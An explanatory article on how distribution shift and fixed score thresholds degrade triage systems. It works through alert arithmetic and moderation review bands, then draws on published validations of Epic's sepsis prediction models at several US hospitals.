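# When Changing Data Broke Score-Based Triage in Hospitals and Content Moderation

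## How score-based triage works and how a change in inputs breaks it

Score-based triage uses a number from a statistical model, the triage score, to decide what happens next to a case. Hospitals use it to pick out patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and to sort medical images. Online platforms use it to decide which posts to delete, which to show to a human moderator and which to leave alone. The score at which the action changes, for example from no alert to alert, is the threshold.

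A hospital or platform usually uses past cases to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable balance between missed cases and false alarms, then leaves it fixed. The balance holds as long as new cases resemble the old ones. When they no longer do, the same model and threshold can produce twice as many alerts, or half as many. Distribution shift is the statistical term for a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives.

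### One case from input to label

For a patient on a hospital ward, the input is whatever the electronic record holds, such as temperature, pulse, blood tests and age. The model turns this into a score of, say, 0.12, which means a 12% risk of sepsis. The hospital's software compares the score with a threshold of 0.10 and sends a nurse an alert. A score of 0.09 would not have triggered an alert. Some days later the chart shows whether the patient had sepsis. This outcome is the label, and without labels nobody can check how well the scores or the threshold are working.

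Content moderation often needs a second threshold. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, write the rule out for a score p, a lower threshold τ_l and an upper threshold τ_u:

- p < τ_l: automatic negative (leave the post up)
- τ_l ≤ p < τ_u: human review
- p ≥ τ_u: automatic positive (remove the post)

The range between the two thresholds is the review band, and the human workload is the number of cases whose scores fall inside it. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 96,000 score below the band, 3,000 inside it and 1,000 above it. If a small drift in the scores pushes 2% of the bottom group over the lower threshold, reviewers receive 1,920 more posts a day and their workload rises by 64%. Because far more posts score below the band than inside it, a small change in scores can greatly change the workload.

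At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a review team, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Engineers can therefore change a threshold without changing the model. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's rulings, noted in its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision that a lower removal threshold catches more violating posts when reviewers are scarce but also deletes more innocent ones.

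The sepsis score above estimates risk, the chance that the patient has the condition, whereas a confidence score estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. A patient with a 3% risk gets the answer "no sepsis" with 97% confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets out the standard formal version, in which one function supplies the answer, another supplies the confidence, and the system withholds its answer whenever the confidence falls below a threshold τ. For a yes-or-no question, a risk of p converts to a confidence equal to the larger of p and 1 − p. A review band from 0.3 to 0.7 on the risk scale is therefore equivalent to requiring 70% confidence.

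*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two ways platforms use moderation models. For posts that users have reported, the platform sets a threshold on the probability of harm and automatically removes posts that score above it. For the much larger volume of new posts, it sets a threshold on the probability of harmlessness, and posts that score above it skip inspection. Both uses compare a score with a fixed cutoff, so a drift in the scores does the same kind of damage.

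The label at the end of the chain deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because the threshold affects which posts get labeled. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, runs a live triage system on posts that simpler filters could not settle. The system passes posts that score below the threshold and sends those above it to a person. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PinSieve* that reviewers routinely label the escalated posts, while passed posts get labels mainly through audits of a sample. Engineers who retrain the model on the labels they get back can reinforce its tendency to pass posts it should escalate, since those mistakes are mostly missing from the data.

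Pinterest corrects its estimate of the miss rate by weighting each audited post by 1/q, where q is the probability that the audit would pick it. If auditors check one in fifty passed posts and find 3 violations, those 3 represent an estimated 150. If reviewers found 850 violations among the escalated posts, the estimated miss rate is 150 / (150 + 850), or 15%. Gao and colleagues report a miss rate of about 13% for the deployed system, which passed 42% of the posts it handled. A platform can't make this estimate without auditing some of the posts it passes.

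### Counting the alerts

Four quantities fix the number of alerts. N is the number of cases and p (from here on) is the prevalence, the share of cases that truly have the condition. Sensitivity, s, is the share of true cases that the system flags at the chosen threshold. The false positive rate, f, is the share of cases without the condition that it flags at the same threshold. There are Np true cases, of which the system flags Nps, and N(1 − p) others, of which it flags N(1 − p)f. So:

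alerts = N[ps + (1 − p)f]

The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases:

PPV = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

N has dropped out. A busier hospital gets more alerts, but their quality depends only on p, s and f.

In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 50 are ill, and the triage system has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10. It flags 40 of the 50 ill patients and 95 of the 950 others. That makes 135 alerts with a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 30%, which many hospitals would accept. Then something raises everyone's score, ill and well alike, while the threshold stays the same. Sensitivity rises to 0.92 and the false positive rate to 0.25, so the ward now gets about 284 alerts with a PPV of about 16%. The system flags 6 more ill patients but raises about 142 more false alarms, roughly 24 for each additional ill patient.

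The table adds a drift in the opposite direction and two changes in how common the illness is.

| Change on the ward of 1,000 | p | s | f | Alerts | Ill patients missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 135 | 10 | 30% |
| All scores drift up | 5% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 284 | 4 | 16% |
| All scores drift down | 5% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 59 | 20 | 51% |
| Illness becomes more common | 10% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 170 | 20 | 47% |
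| Illness becomes rare | 1% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 107 | 2 | 7% |

The downward drift is more dangerous because it looks like an improvement. Staff see fewer alerts, and a larger share of them are correct, but the system misses twice as many ill patients.

An increase in alerts is ambiguous too, since it may mean that the scores have gone wrong or that more people are ill. In the second case, the extra alerts are better than the old ones, but *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* points out that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital that lacks the staff to answer them.

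### Ranking and threshold performance

Developers tend to report a model's quality as its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 means ordering no better than chance. The AUROC does not depend on the alert threshold. In the invented ward, if the scores of the ill and of the well each follow a bell curve of the same width, the AUROC is about 0.93 both before and after the upward drift. The drift raised everyone's score by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which doubled the alerts but barely changed the order of the patients. An engineer watching only the AUROC would miss the change.

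Rabanser and Papernot prove a related point from the other side. Any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order leaves the same cases at the top, so a system that always accepted the top 40% would go on accepting exactly the same ones. It follows that a pure upward drift would do no harm to a hospital that alerted on a fixed share of its patients. It harms a hospital that alerts at a fixed score. (A fixed share has its own defect: it holds the number of alerts steady through an epidemic, when the number ought to rise.)

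Besides good ranking, a fixed threshold needs calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 0.10, about one in ten should turn out to have sepsis. Doctors treating hormonal disease often act at a set level of risk. The review *From explainability to clinical actionability* points out that good discrimination in this setting shows that sicker patients tend to score higher, but does not show whether one patient's estimate is accurate enough to act on.

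Operators also rely on calibration to estimate how many mistakes their system makes. In Muric and Minton's framework, the expected number of wrongful automatic removals is the sum of (1 − score) over all posts above the upper threshold. For a thousand posts scored at 0.98, the formula gives 20 wrongful removals. This assumes perfect calibration. If new material arrives and only 80% of the posts scored at 0.98 break the rules, 200 of the thousand removals are wrong, but the formula still gives 20.

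A change in inputs can do more than shift every score by the same amount. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports a test on old hospital records of a sepsis model trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010, with a fixed risk threshold of 10%. Per 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had for 2008 to 2010 admissions. A uniform shift would have increased one type of error and reduced the other. Both increased, so the model had probably become worse at ranking patients by risk, in which case no new threshold could have fully restored its old performance.

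### What can change

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the view of an expert group that the British medicines regulator convened. It classifies shifts by what has changed statistically: the inputs X, the outcome y, or the relation between the two.

When the inputs change, the model scores a different mix of people or posts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that buys rural practices and begins treating different patients. The case mix, or make-up of the patients arriving, has changed, though any one set of readings may carry the same risk as before. In mild cases, Rotalinti and colleagues note, the model still ranks patients correctly, but the proportion above the treatment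 threshold changes substantially. In severe cases, the ranking also gets worse. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson and colleagues, includes a model for the course of rheumatoid arthritis whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

A change in prevalence, or how common a condition is, changes a test's PPV even if s and f stay the same. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested one model on images from three sources. At Emory University 27 of 103 masses were malignant, in the Duke University test set 36 of 78, and in a set from the company iCAD 447 of 449. With the invented s = 0.80 and f = 0.10, the PPV would be 74% at Emory, 87% at Duke and nearly 100% on the iCAD images. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*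 describes this shift as the easiest to correct, at least in simple linear models, but adds that the prevalence of a disease's causes varies from place to place, so the disease may arise in different ways at two hospitals with equal rates of it.

When the relation between input and outcome changes, the same readings imply a different risk. For example, once doctors prescribed statins widely, a risk model built on earlier patients no longer matched the rate of heart disease in people with the same profile. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis much faster, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020. The definition of the outcome can also change. Hospitals use competing criteria for sepsis, so a model trained on one definition may perform poorly where doctors apply another.

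Measuring equipment can change while the patients stay the same. Older troponin tests, which look for a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, came back positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests come back positive in a variety of conditions, so a model trained on the old test misinterprets results from the new one. Imaging researchers call the equivalent problem with scanners acquisition shift, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* ranks it among the most notorious in the field. In one retrospective evaluation, a software upgrade on mammography machines tripled the share of women whom an unchanged model would have called back for more tests. Changes in record-keeping software can have the same effect. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the hospital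 switched data systems, because the new system stored identical measurements slightly differently.

These categories overlap in practice. Rotalinti and colleagues classify new equipment as a change in inputs, and they concede that nobody can yet tell how much each of several simultaneous causes contributes to a model's decline. Sepsis alerts help shift their own data, because the early treatment they prompt changes the patients' condition, the tests that doctors order and the eventual diagnoses. The group also counts a deliberate change of threshold as a change in the relation between input and outcome. This doesn't fit its own definition, because moving a cutoff doesn't change the relation between a patient's readings and the disease.

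### Losing the reviewers

A triage system can also fail without any shift in the data if there are too few people to review the cases in the review band. Muric and Minton include a constraint that the number of cases in the band must not exceed a budget B. If B falls, thresholds that used to satisfy the constraint no longer do.

If the platform from the earlier example, with 3,000 posts a day in its review band, loses two thirds of its moderators, the rest can handle only 1,000 posts a day. After a week 14,000 posts are waiting, even though every one was scored correctly. The platform can let the queue grow, which leaves those posts up or down by default. It can also raise the lower threshold and miss more violations, or lower the upper one and delete more innocent posts. *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of Facebook's review queues, treats staffing and thresholds as a single problem because how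 well the company uses its reviewers depends on the cutoffs it sets for every market and queue.

Meta also ranks the queue so that reviewers first see posts that could lead to offline harm or reach a large audience, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). Ranking determines which posts wait but adds no review capacity. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) quotes the message that some users got after reporting a post: because of a high volume of reports, "we weren't able to review your report this time".

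Reviewer numbers can fall deliberately as well as accidentally. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to AI-first enforcement, in which people still make the most consequential decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Meta makes each step conditional on the new system consistently beating the existing ones in tests, which can only use posts available at the time.

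### Confident errors on unfamiliar input

A review band sends cases with middling scores to a person. It protects against unfamiliar cases only if they get middling scores, but models often score them near 0 or 1, so they bypass review.

Part of the reason is how the score is calculated. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies a very common type of neural network, which applies a different linear function in each region of its input space. As an input moves away from the training data in a straight line, it eventually enters a last region and stays there. In that region, the gap between the network's raw outputs for "yes" and "no" almost always grows in proportion to the distance t. The final step converts the gap into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). If the gap is 0.5t, the score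 is 0.73 at t = 2, 0.993 at t = 10 and 0.99995 at t = 20. The score reflects which side of a boundary the input lies on and how far away it is, not whether it resembles any training example, so a very strange input can get a very confident score.

Most shifts in hospitals and on platforms are much milder than that, so we can't conclude much about them from the theorem alone, but the experimental results are more worrying. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 models on satellite images with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.15, yet the models remained overconfident, and a rule that deferred low-confidence images deferred almost none. Setting aside the tenth of images on which the models were least confident helped when the images were clean. That benefit shrank to zero as the corruption worsened,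 and became negative for the most overconfident models.

Standard recalibration did not fix the overconfidence of the models pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures. After a one-number correction fitted on clean images, the average gap between their confidence and accuracy was still about 40 percentage points under moderate cloud. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues had found the same weakness in an early large comparison of such methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the overconfident models' internal representation of an image barely changes as the image degrades, so the confidence computed from it barely changes either. Their evidence is a correlation across about fifteen models, one of which does not fit the pattern.

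Tests on medical images gave similar results to those on satellite images. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer-detection model on tissue images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data, and found that holding back low-confidence cases no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones. In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) compared a range of confidence scores on four biomedical tasks under many kinds of shift, and found that none reliably prevented silent failures.

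In a sepsis model, the unfamiliar input may be missing data. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which the timing of the order was more predictive than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. A model that uses this kind of information relies partly on what doctors already suspect. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a danger that it calls theoretical. Depending on how the software treats missing values, an untested patient may get a low score simply because there are no test results. That score could then reassure the doctor, who delays the tests that would have raised it.

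## Sepsis alerts that behaved differently from hospital to hospital

Many American hospitals get their sepsis alerts from the company that supplies their patient-record software. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic Systems' software runs in 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Epic released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers at some of these hospitals later compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes and found that it worked tolerably in some places and hardly at all in others.

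### One formula for every hospital

Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. The software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results into a total z, and converts z into a risk with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Developers fit the weights with a penalty on large values, which limits how closely the formula can follow chance patterns in the training data. The inputs include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures, and medications such as antibiotics. Epic fitted the weights to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, using records from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

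The software gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Epic recommended an alert threshold from 5 to 8 and let each hospital choose its own.

Because the weights are fixed, hospitals with different local habits can get different alerts for similar patients. Suppose an antibiotic order adds 0.5 to z (an invented figure) and the score is the risk in percent. The order would then raise a patient's score from 4 to 6.4, enough to trigger an alert at a hospital with a threshold of 6. If surgeons there prescribe precautionary antibiotics more freely than doctors at the three original systems did, more of their patients will cross the threshold without being any sicker.

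### Michigan's test and Epic's reply

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, alerted staff when a patient's sepsis score reached 6. Researchers there later analyzed the scores that Epic's software had calculated during 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those stays. The researchers left out stays in which a score could have set off an alert, so that the alerts would not influence the result.

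Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. A threshold of 6 flagged 18% of the patients, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, while flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18%.

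Epic objected to the researchers' threshold of 6. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying that 6 would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher value would suit attending physicians and nurses. Epic called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said that each health system has to tune the threshold for its own users.

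This reply doesn't help Epic much. Michigan's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's real alerts, and 6 was within Epic's recommended range, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. That threshold still missed two thirds of the cases, and a higher one would have missed more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the gap between 0.63 and 0.76, because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

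Epic had a stronger argument when it pointed to 183 patients whom the model would probably have helped. They had sepsis, the score flagged them, and they had not received antibiotics promptly. This benefit is real, but to get it the hospital would have had to check 6,971 flagged patients, or about 38 for each of the 183.

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals and between departments, and a model built this way learns to predict the cases that clinicians notice, at the time they notice them. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Epic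 had measured performance on a task that was easier and less useful to doctors, though Singh did not say that the company had made a mistake in its analysis.

### Nine hospitals and a pooled estimate

The poor result at Michigan could have been peculiar to that site, so *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) examined version 1 of the model at nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. That period includes the pandemic, which itself disrupted sepsis alerts. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

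The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. On a cancer ward, patients without sepsis may also have a fever, a fast pulse and abnormal blood counts. This overlap lowers the AUROC, even if the model and the septic patients are the same as at a hospital whose other patients are healthier.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for each hospital, which Lyons supplied. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% of encounters, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. Those two account for most of the relationship between AUROC and sepsis rate. Among the other seven, a hospital with 8.2% sepsis had an AUROC of 0.70, almost as good as the 0.72 at one with 4.8%. The lowest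 AUROC of the seven, 0.60, was at a hospital with a middling rate of 6.5%, so a hospital could not have predicted its AUROC from its sepsis rate alone.

Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). All eleven results were below 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. Heterogeneity in the meta-analysis was 99.7%, meaning that nearly all of the variation between sites reflects real differences rather than chance. Those differences need not be large. Each site contributed tens of thousands of patients, so chance variation was tiny, and even modest real differences would have made up most of the total. The range from 0.54 to 0.72 is a better guide to how much the sites differed.

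The eleven results also come from only ten places, because both Michigan studies used the same medical center over overlapping dates. One study covered nine of the ten.

### Scores that followed doctors' orders

In the second Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues asked whether the score alerted doctors to anything they did not already suspect. They analyzed 77,582 hospital stays from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. A high score that appears after such an order gives the clinician no new warning.

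The researchers took each patient's highest score within a time window and recalculated the results as they closed the window earlier and earlier.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at 6 | PPV at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

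Before hospital staff had acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the score had an AUROC of 0.47, which is no better than chance at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not.

Some of the fall occurred because any model has less information early in a stay. The median septic patient had 22 orders on file at the time of the first relevant one, compared with 79 by the time the criteria were met. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 gives a crude idea of how much clinicians' own actions contributed to the Epic score's performance.

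The results for different orders support this reading. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first blood culture order, which doctors often place when they strongly suspect sepsis. It was 0.61 when the cutoff was the first order for fluids, which doctors give for many reasons.

Because the study covered only one medical center, it can't show why version 1 varied between hospitals. But a score that depends on when doctors order cultures and antibiotics will probably change at a hospital where doctors order them at different times or for different patients.

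### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It consists of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. A tree can treat the same reading differently in different patients, so a pulse of 110 can count for more when blood pressure is low. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

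Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 of the model at four health systems from the day each one switched it on. The data cover 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis. All four systems had tuned version 2 beforehand. It triggered the live alerts, while version 1, which had triggered them before the switch, ran silently on the same patients. Michigan switched in November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published their criticism of version 1.

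Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92 in this comparison, up from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The hospitals did not necessarily use that threshold for their alerts. The last column below is calculated from the formula for the number of alerts, assuming one alert per flagged encounter.

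| Health system | Sepsis rate | Score that catches 60% | AUROC | False positive rate | PPV | Flagged per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 17% | 13% | about 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 12% | 26% | about 150 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 6% | 25% | about 80 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 4% | 20% | about 50 |

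For the same sensitivity, staff at Michigan would have to check almost four times as many patients per thousand as staff at MetroHealth. The table also shows that the AUROC is a poor guide to the quality of alerts. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If Oregon had MetroHealth's sepsis rate and kept its own false positive rate, its PPV would fall from 26% to about 8%.

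Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, 72% and 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large academic centers that take complicated cases. The difference between sites thus resembles the one Lyons and colleagues had seen with version 1, although the new model performs better.

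Version 2 seems to rely less on whether doctors already suspect sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, no site's AUROC fell by more than 0.03.

The study excluded some sepsis cases, which makes its results look better than they might on a ward. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases are counted as missed, Michigan's sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

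The other difficulty is that the alerts were live, so they could affect which patients counted as having sepsis. The study's definition requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues respond that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four systems, and that staff were already used to alerts from version 1. It is therefore unlikely that the alerts distorted the count of sepsis cases by much, though they could have had a small effect.

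### Copying a threshold from one site to another

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, patients whose highest score lay between 14 and 36 would no longer have triggered an alert, and sensitivity would have dropped below 60%. The size of the drop depends on how many septic patients peaked in that range. If, hypothetically, half of those caught at 14 did, Michigan would have caught about 400 of its 1,345 cases instead of about 800. As with the downward drift on the invented ward, staff might well have taken the drop in alerts for an improvement.

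If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more than 60% of its sepsis cases but raised more false alarms. Emory's data include 52,540 encounters without sepsis over two months, so each percentage point added to the false positive rate would have meant about 525 more encounters flagged in error.

A compromise value would not solve the problem. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, but based on these figures, 25 would catch less than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three.

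Part of the spread from 14 to 37 may come from the tuning, because each health system had retrained the model on its own records. A score of 14 at Michigan therefore came from a different set of decision trees than a 14 at Emory. Hospitals can't convert between the scores by treating them as absolute risks, since a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Wong and colleagues could not say how an untuned version would have behaved at the four systems.

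There is evidence on the untuned version from Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals in the Boston area. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied 31,951 hospitalizations there from August to October 2024, while the model ran silently. With a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and the PPV 14.5%. Those averages conceal large differences between age groups:

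| Age group | Sepsis rate | Sensitivity at 25 | False positive rate at 25 | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 0.8% | about 1% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 8.9% | about 10% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 32.2% | about 35% |

With the same threshold, the model flagged roughly one in a hundred young patients and one in three old patients. About a quarter of the Tufts patients were over 69, and the overall alert rate was 14%. At a hospital where half the patients were over 69, with everything else unchanged, the rate would be about 21%. Age alone can therefore increase the alert workload by half, before accounting for differences in equipment, record-keeping or medical practice.

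The Tufts study also shows that measured accuracy depends heavily on how researchers count. Most evaluations, including the main results of Wong and colleagues, judge each hospital stay by its highest score, and by that method the AUROC at Tufts was 0.86. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of the score, the average AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

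They argue that the usual method makes the model look better than it is. Patients without sepsis tend to go home within hours, which leaves less time for a false alarm, and the method ignores false alarms in septic patients that occur long before the sepsis does. The hourly method's results depend on the time window the researchers choose, but it is still closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues found something similar when they looked 12 hours ahead. Staff would have to assess between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case, and silencing repeat alerts would reduce the number of alerts without making the rest more accurate.

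### When the definition of sepsis changes

Hospitals that use the same model and threshold may still define sepsis differently. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.63 in the first Michigan study but 0.83 in another study that identified cases by diagnosis codes. The two studies also had different patients, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the definition.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did isolate it in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the northeastern United States, and ran it silently from March to August 2024. They then checked the same scores for 198,494 encounters against three commonly used definitions of sepsis.

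Sepsis-3 is common in research, and Epic uses it to train the model. It requires a suspected infection and organ failure. SEP-1, the basis of official quality reporting, requires organ failure and at least two signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. The CDC designed the Adult Sepsis Event to track sepsis across the population. It requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ failure, so it excludes many patients whose doctors suspected an infection and then ruled it out.

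| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

All three rows cover the same patients with the same scores. About one in nine alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, and one in seventeen under the Adult Sepsis Event. The score ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its PPV was low because SEP-1 counted the fewest patients as septic.

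The best threshold also varied within the system. Under Sepsis-3, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms for all encounters was 9, which caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of encounters. For patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 18, which still flagged 36% of them. Dutta and colleagues used one trained model throughout, so differences in tuning can't explain this gap.

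Ranking was less accurate in departments with sicker patients. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where almost everyone has abnormal readings. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports a similar contrast at another hospital, where 95% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% did in intensive care. Significance also depends on the number of patients in each department, so these percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. In some departments, white blood cell counts, a standard sign of infection, did not distinguish septic patients from others. These differences reduced the performance of fixed-rule scores more than that of machine-learning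 models.

Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test for reliance on doctors' suspicions and concluded that version 2 did not rely on them to any significant degree, but their results were less clear-cut. Removing scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made little or no difference. Keeping only scores from before the first lactate test lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 to 0.75, although precision improved.

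### A model that kept its ranking in new hospitals

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a counter-example to version 1. A Gaussian process estimates a patient's readings between measurements, which nurses and laboratories take at irregular intervals. A recurrent neural network then processes the completed series in order, updating the patient's risk as it goes. Duke's researchers trained the model on hospital encounters from October 2014 to December 2015, and the hospital later began using it in its emergency department. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that they had not yet shown that it would work elsewhere.

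Researchers later tested it on 2020 and 2021 records from four emergency departments at Summa Health, a nonprofit system in northeastern Ohio. Two of the departments were attached to hospitals and two were freestanding. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four, far above any version 1 result in the meta-analysis. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes such results as uncommon among sepsis models.

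The result shows that a sepsis model can move from a large academic hospital to community sites several years later and still rank patients well. The conditions were favorable, though. All four sites were emergency departments, where Epic's version 2 also does best. Duke's developers had defined sepsis by signs of inflammation, a blood culture order and organ failure. That is close to SEP-1, the definition on which version 2 reached 0.94. The AUROC also does not show how many alerts Duke's threshold would produce in Ohio.

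### Ten years of records

A model's performance can also decline at a single hospital over time. STAT, a health news outlet, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this on a decade of hospital records. They did not have Epic's model, so they built a reconstruction from the features it uses. The reconstruction's AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over the decade.

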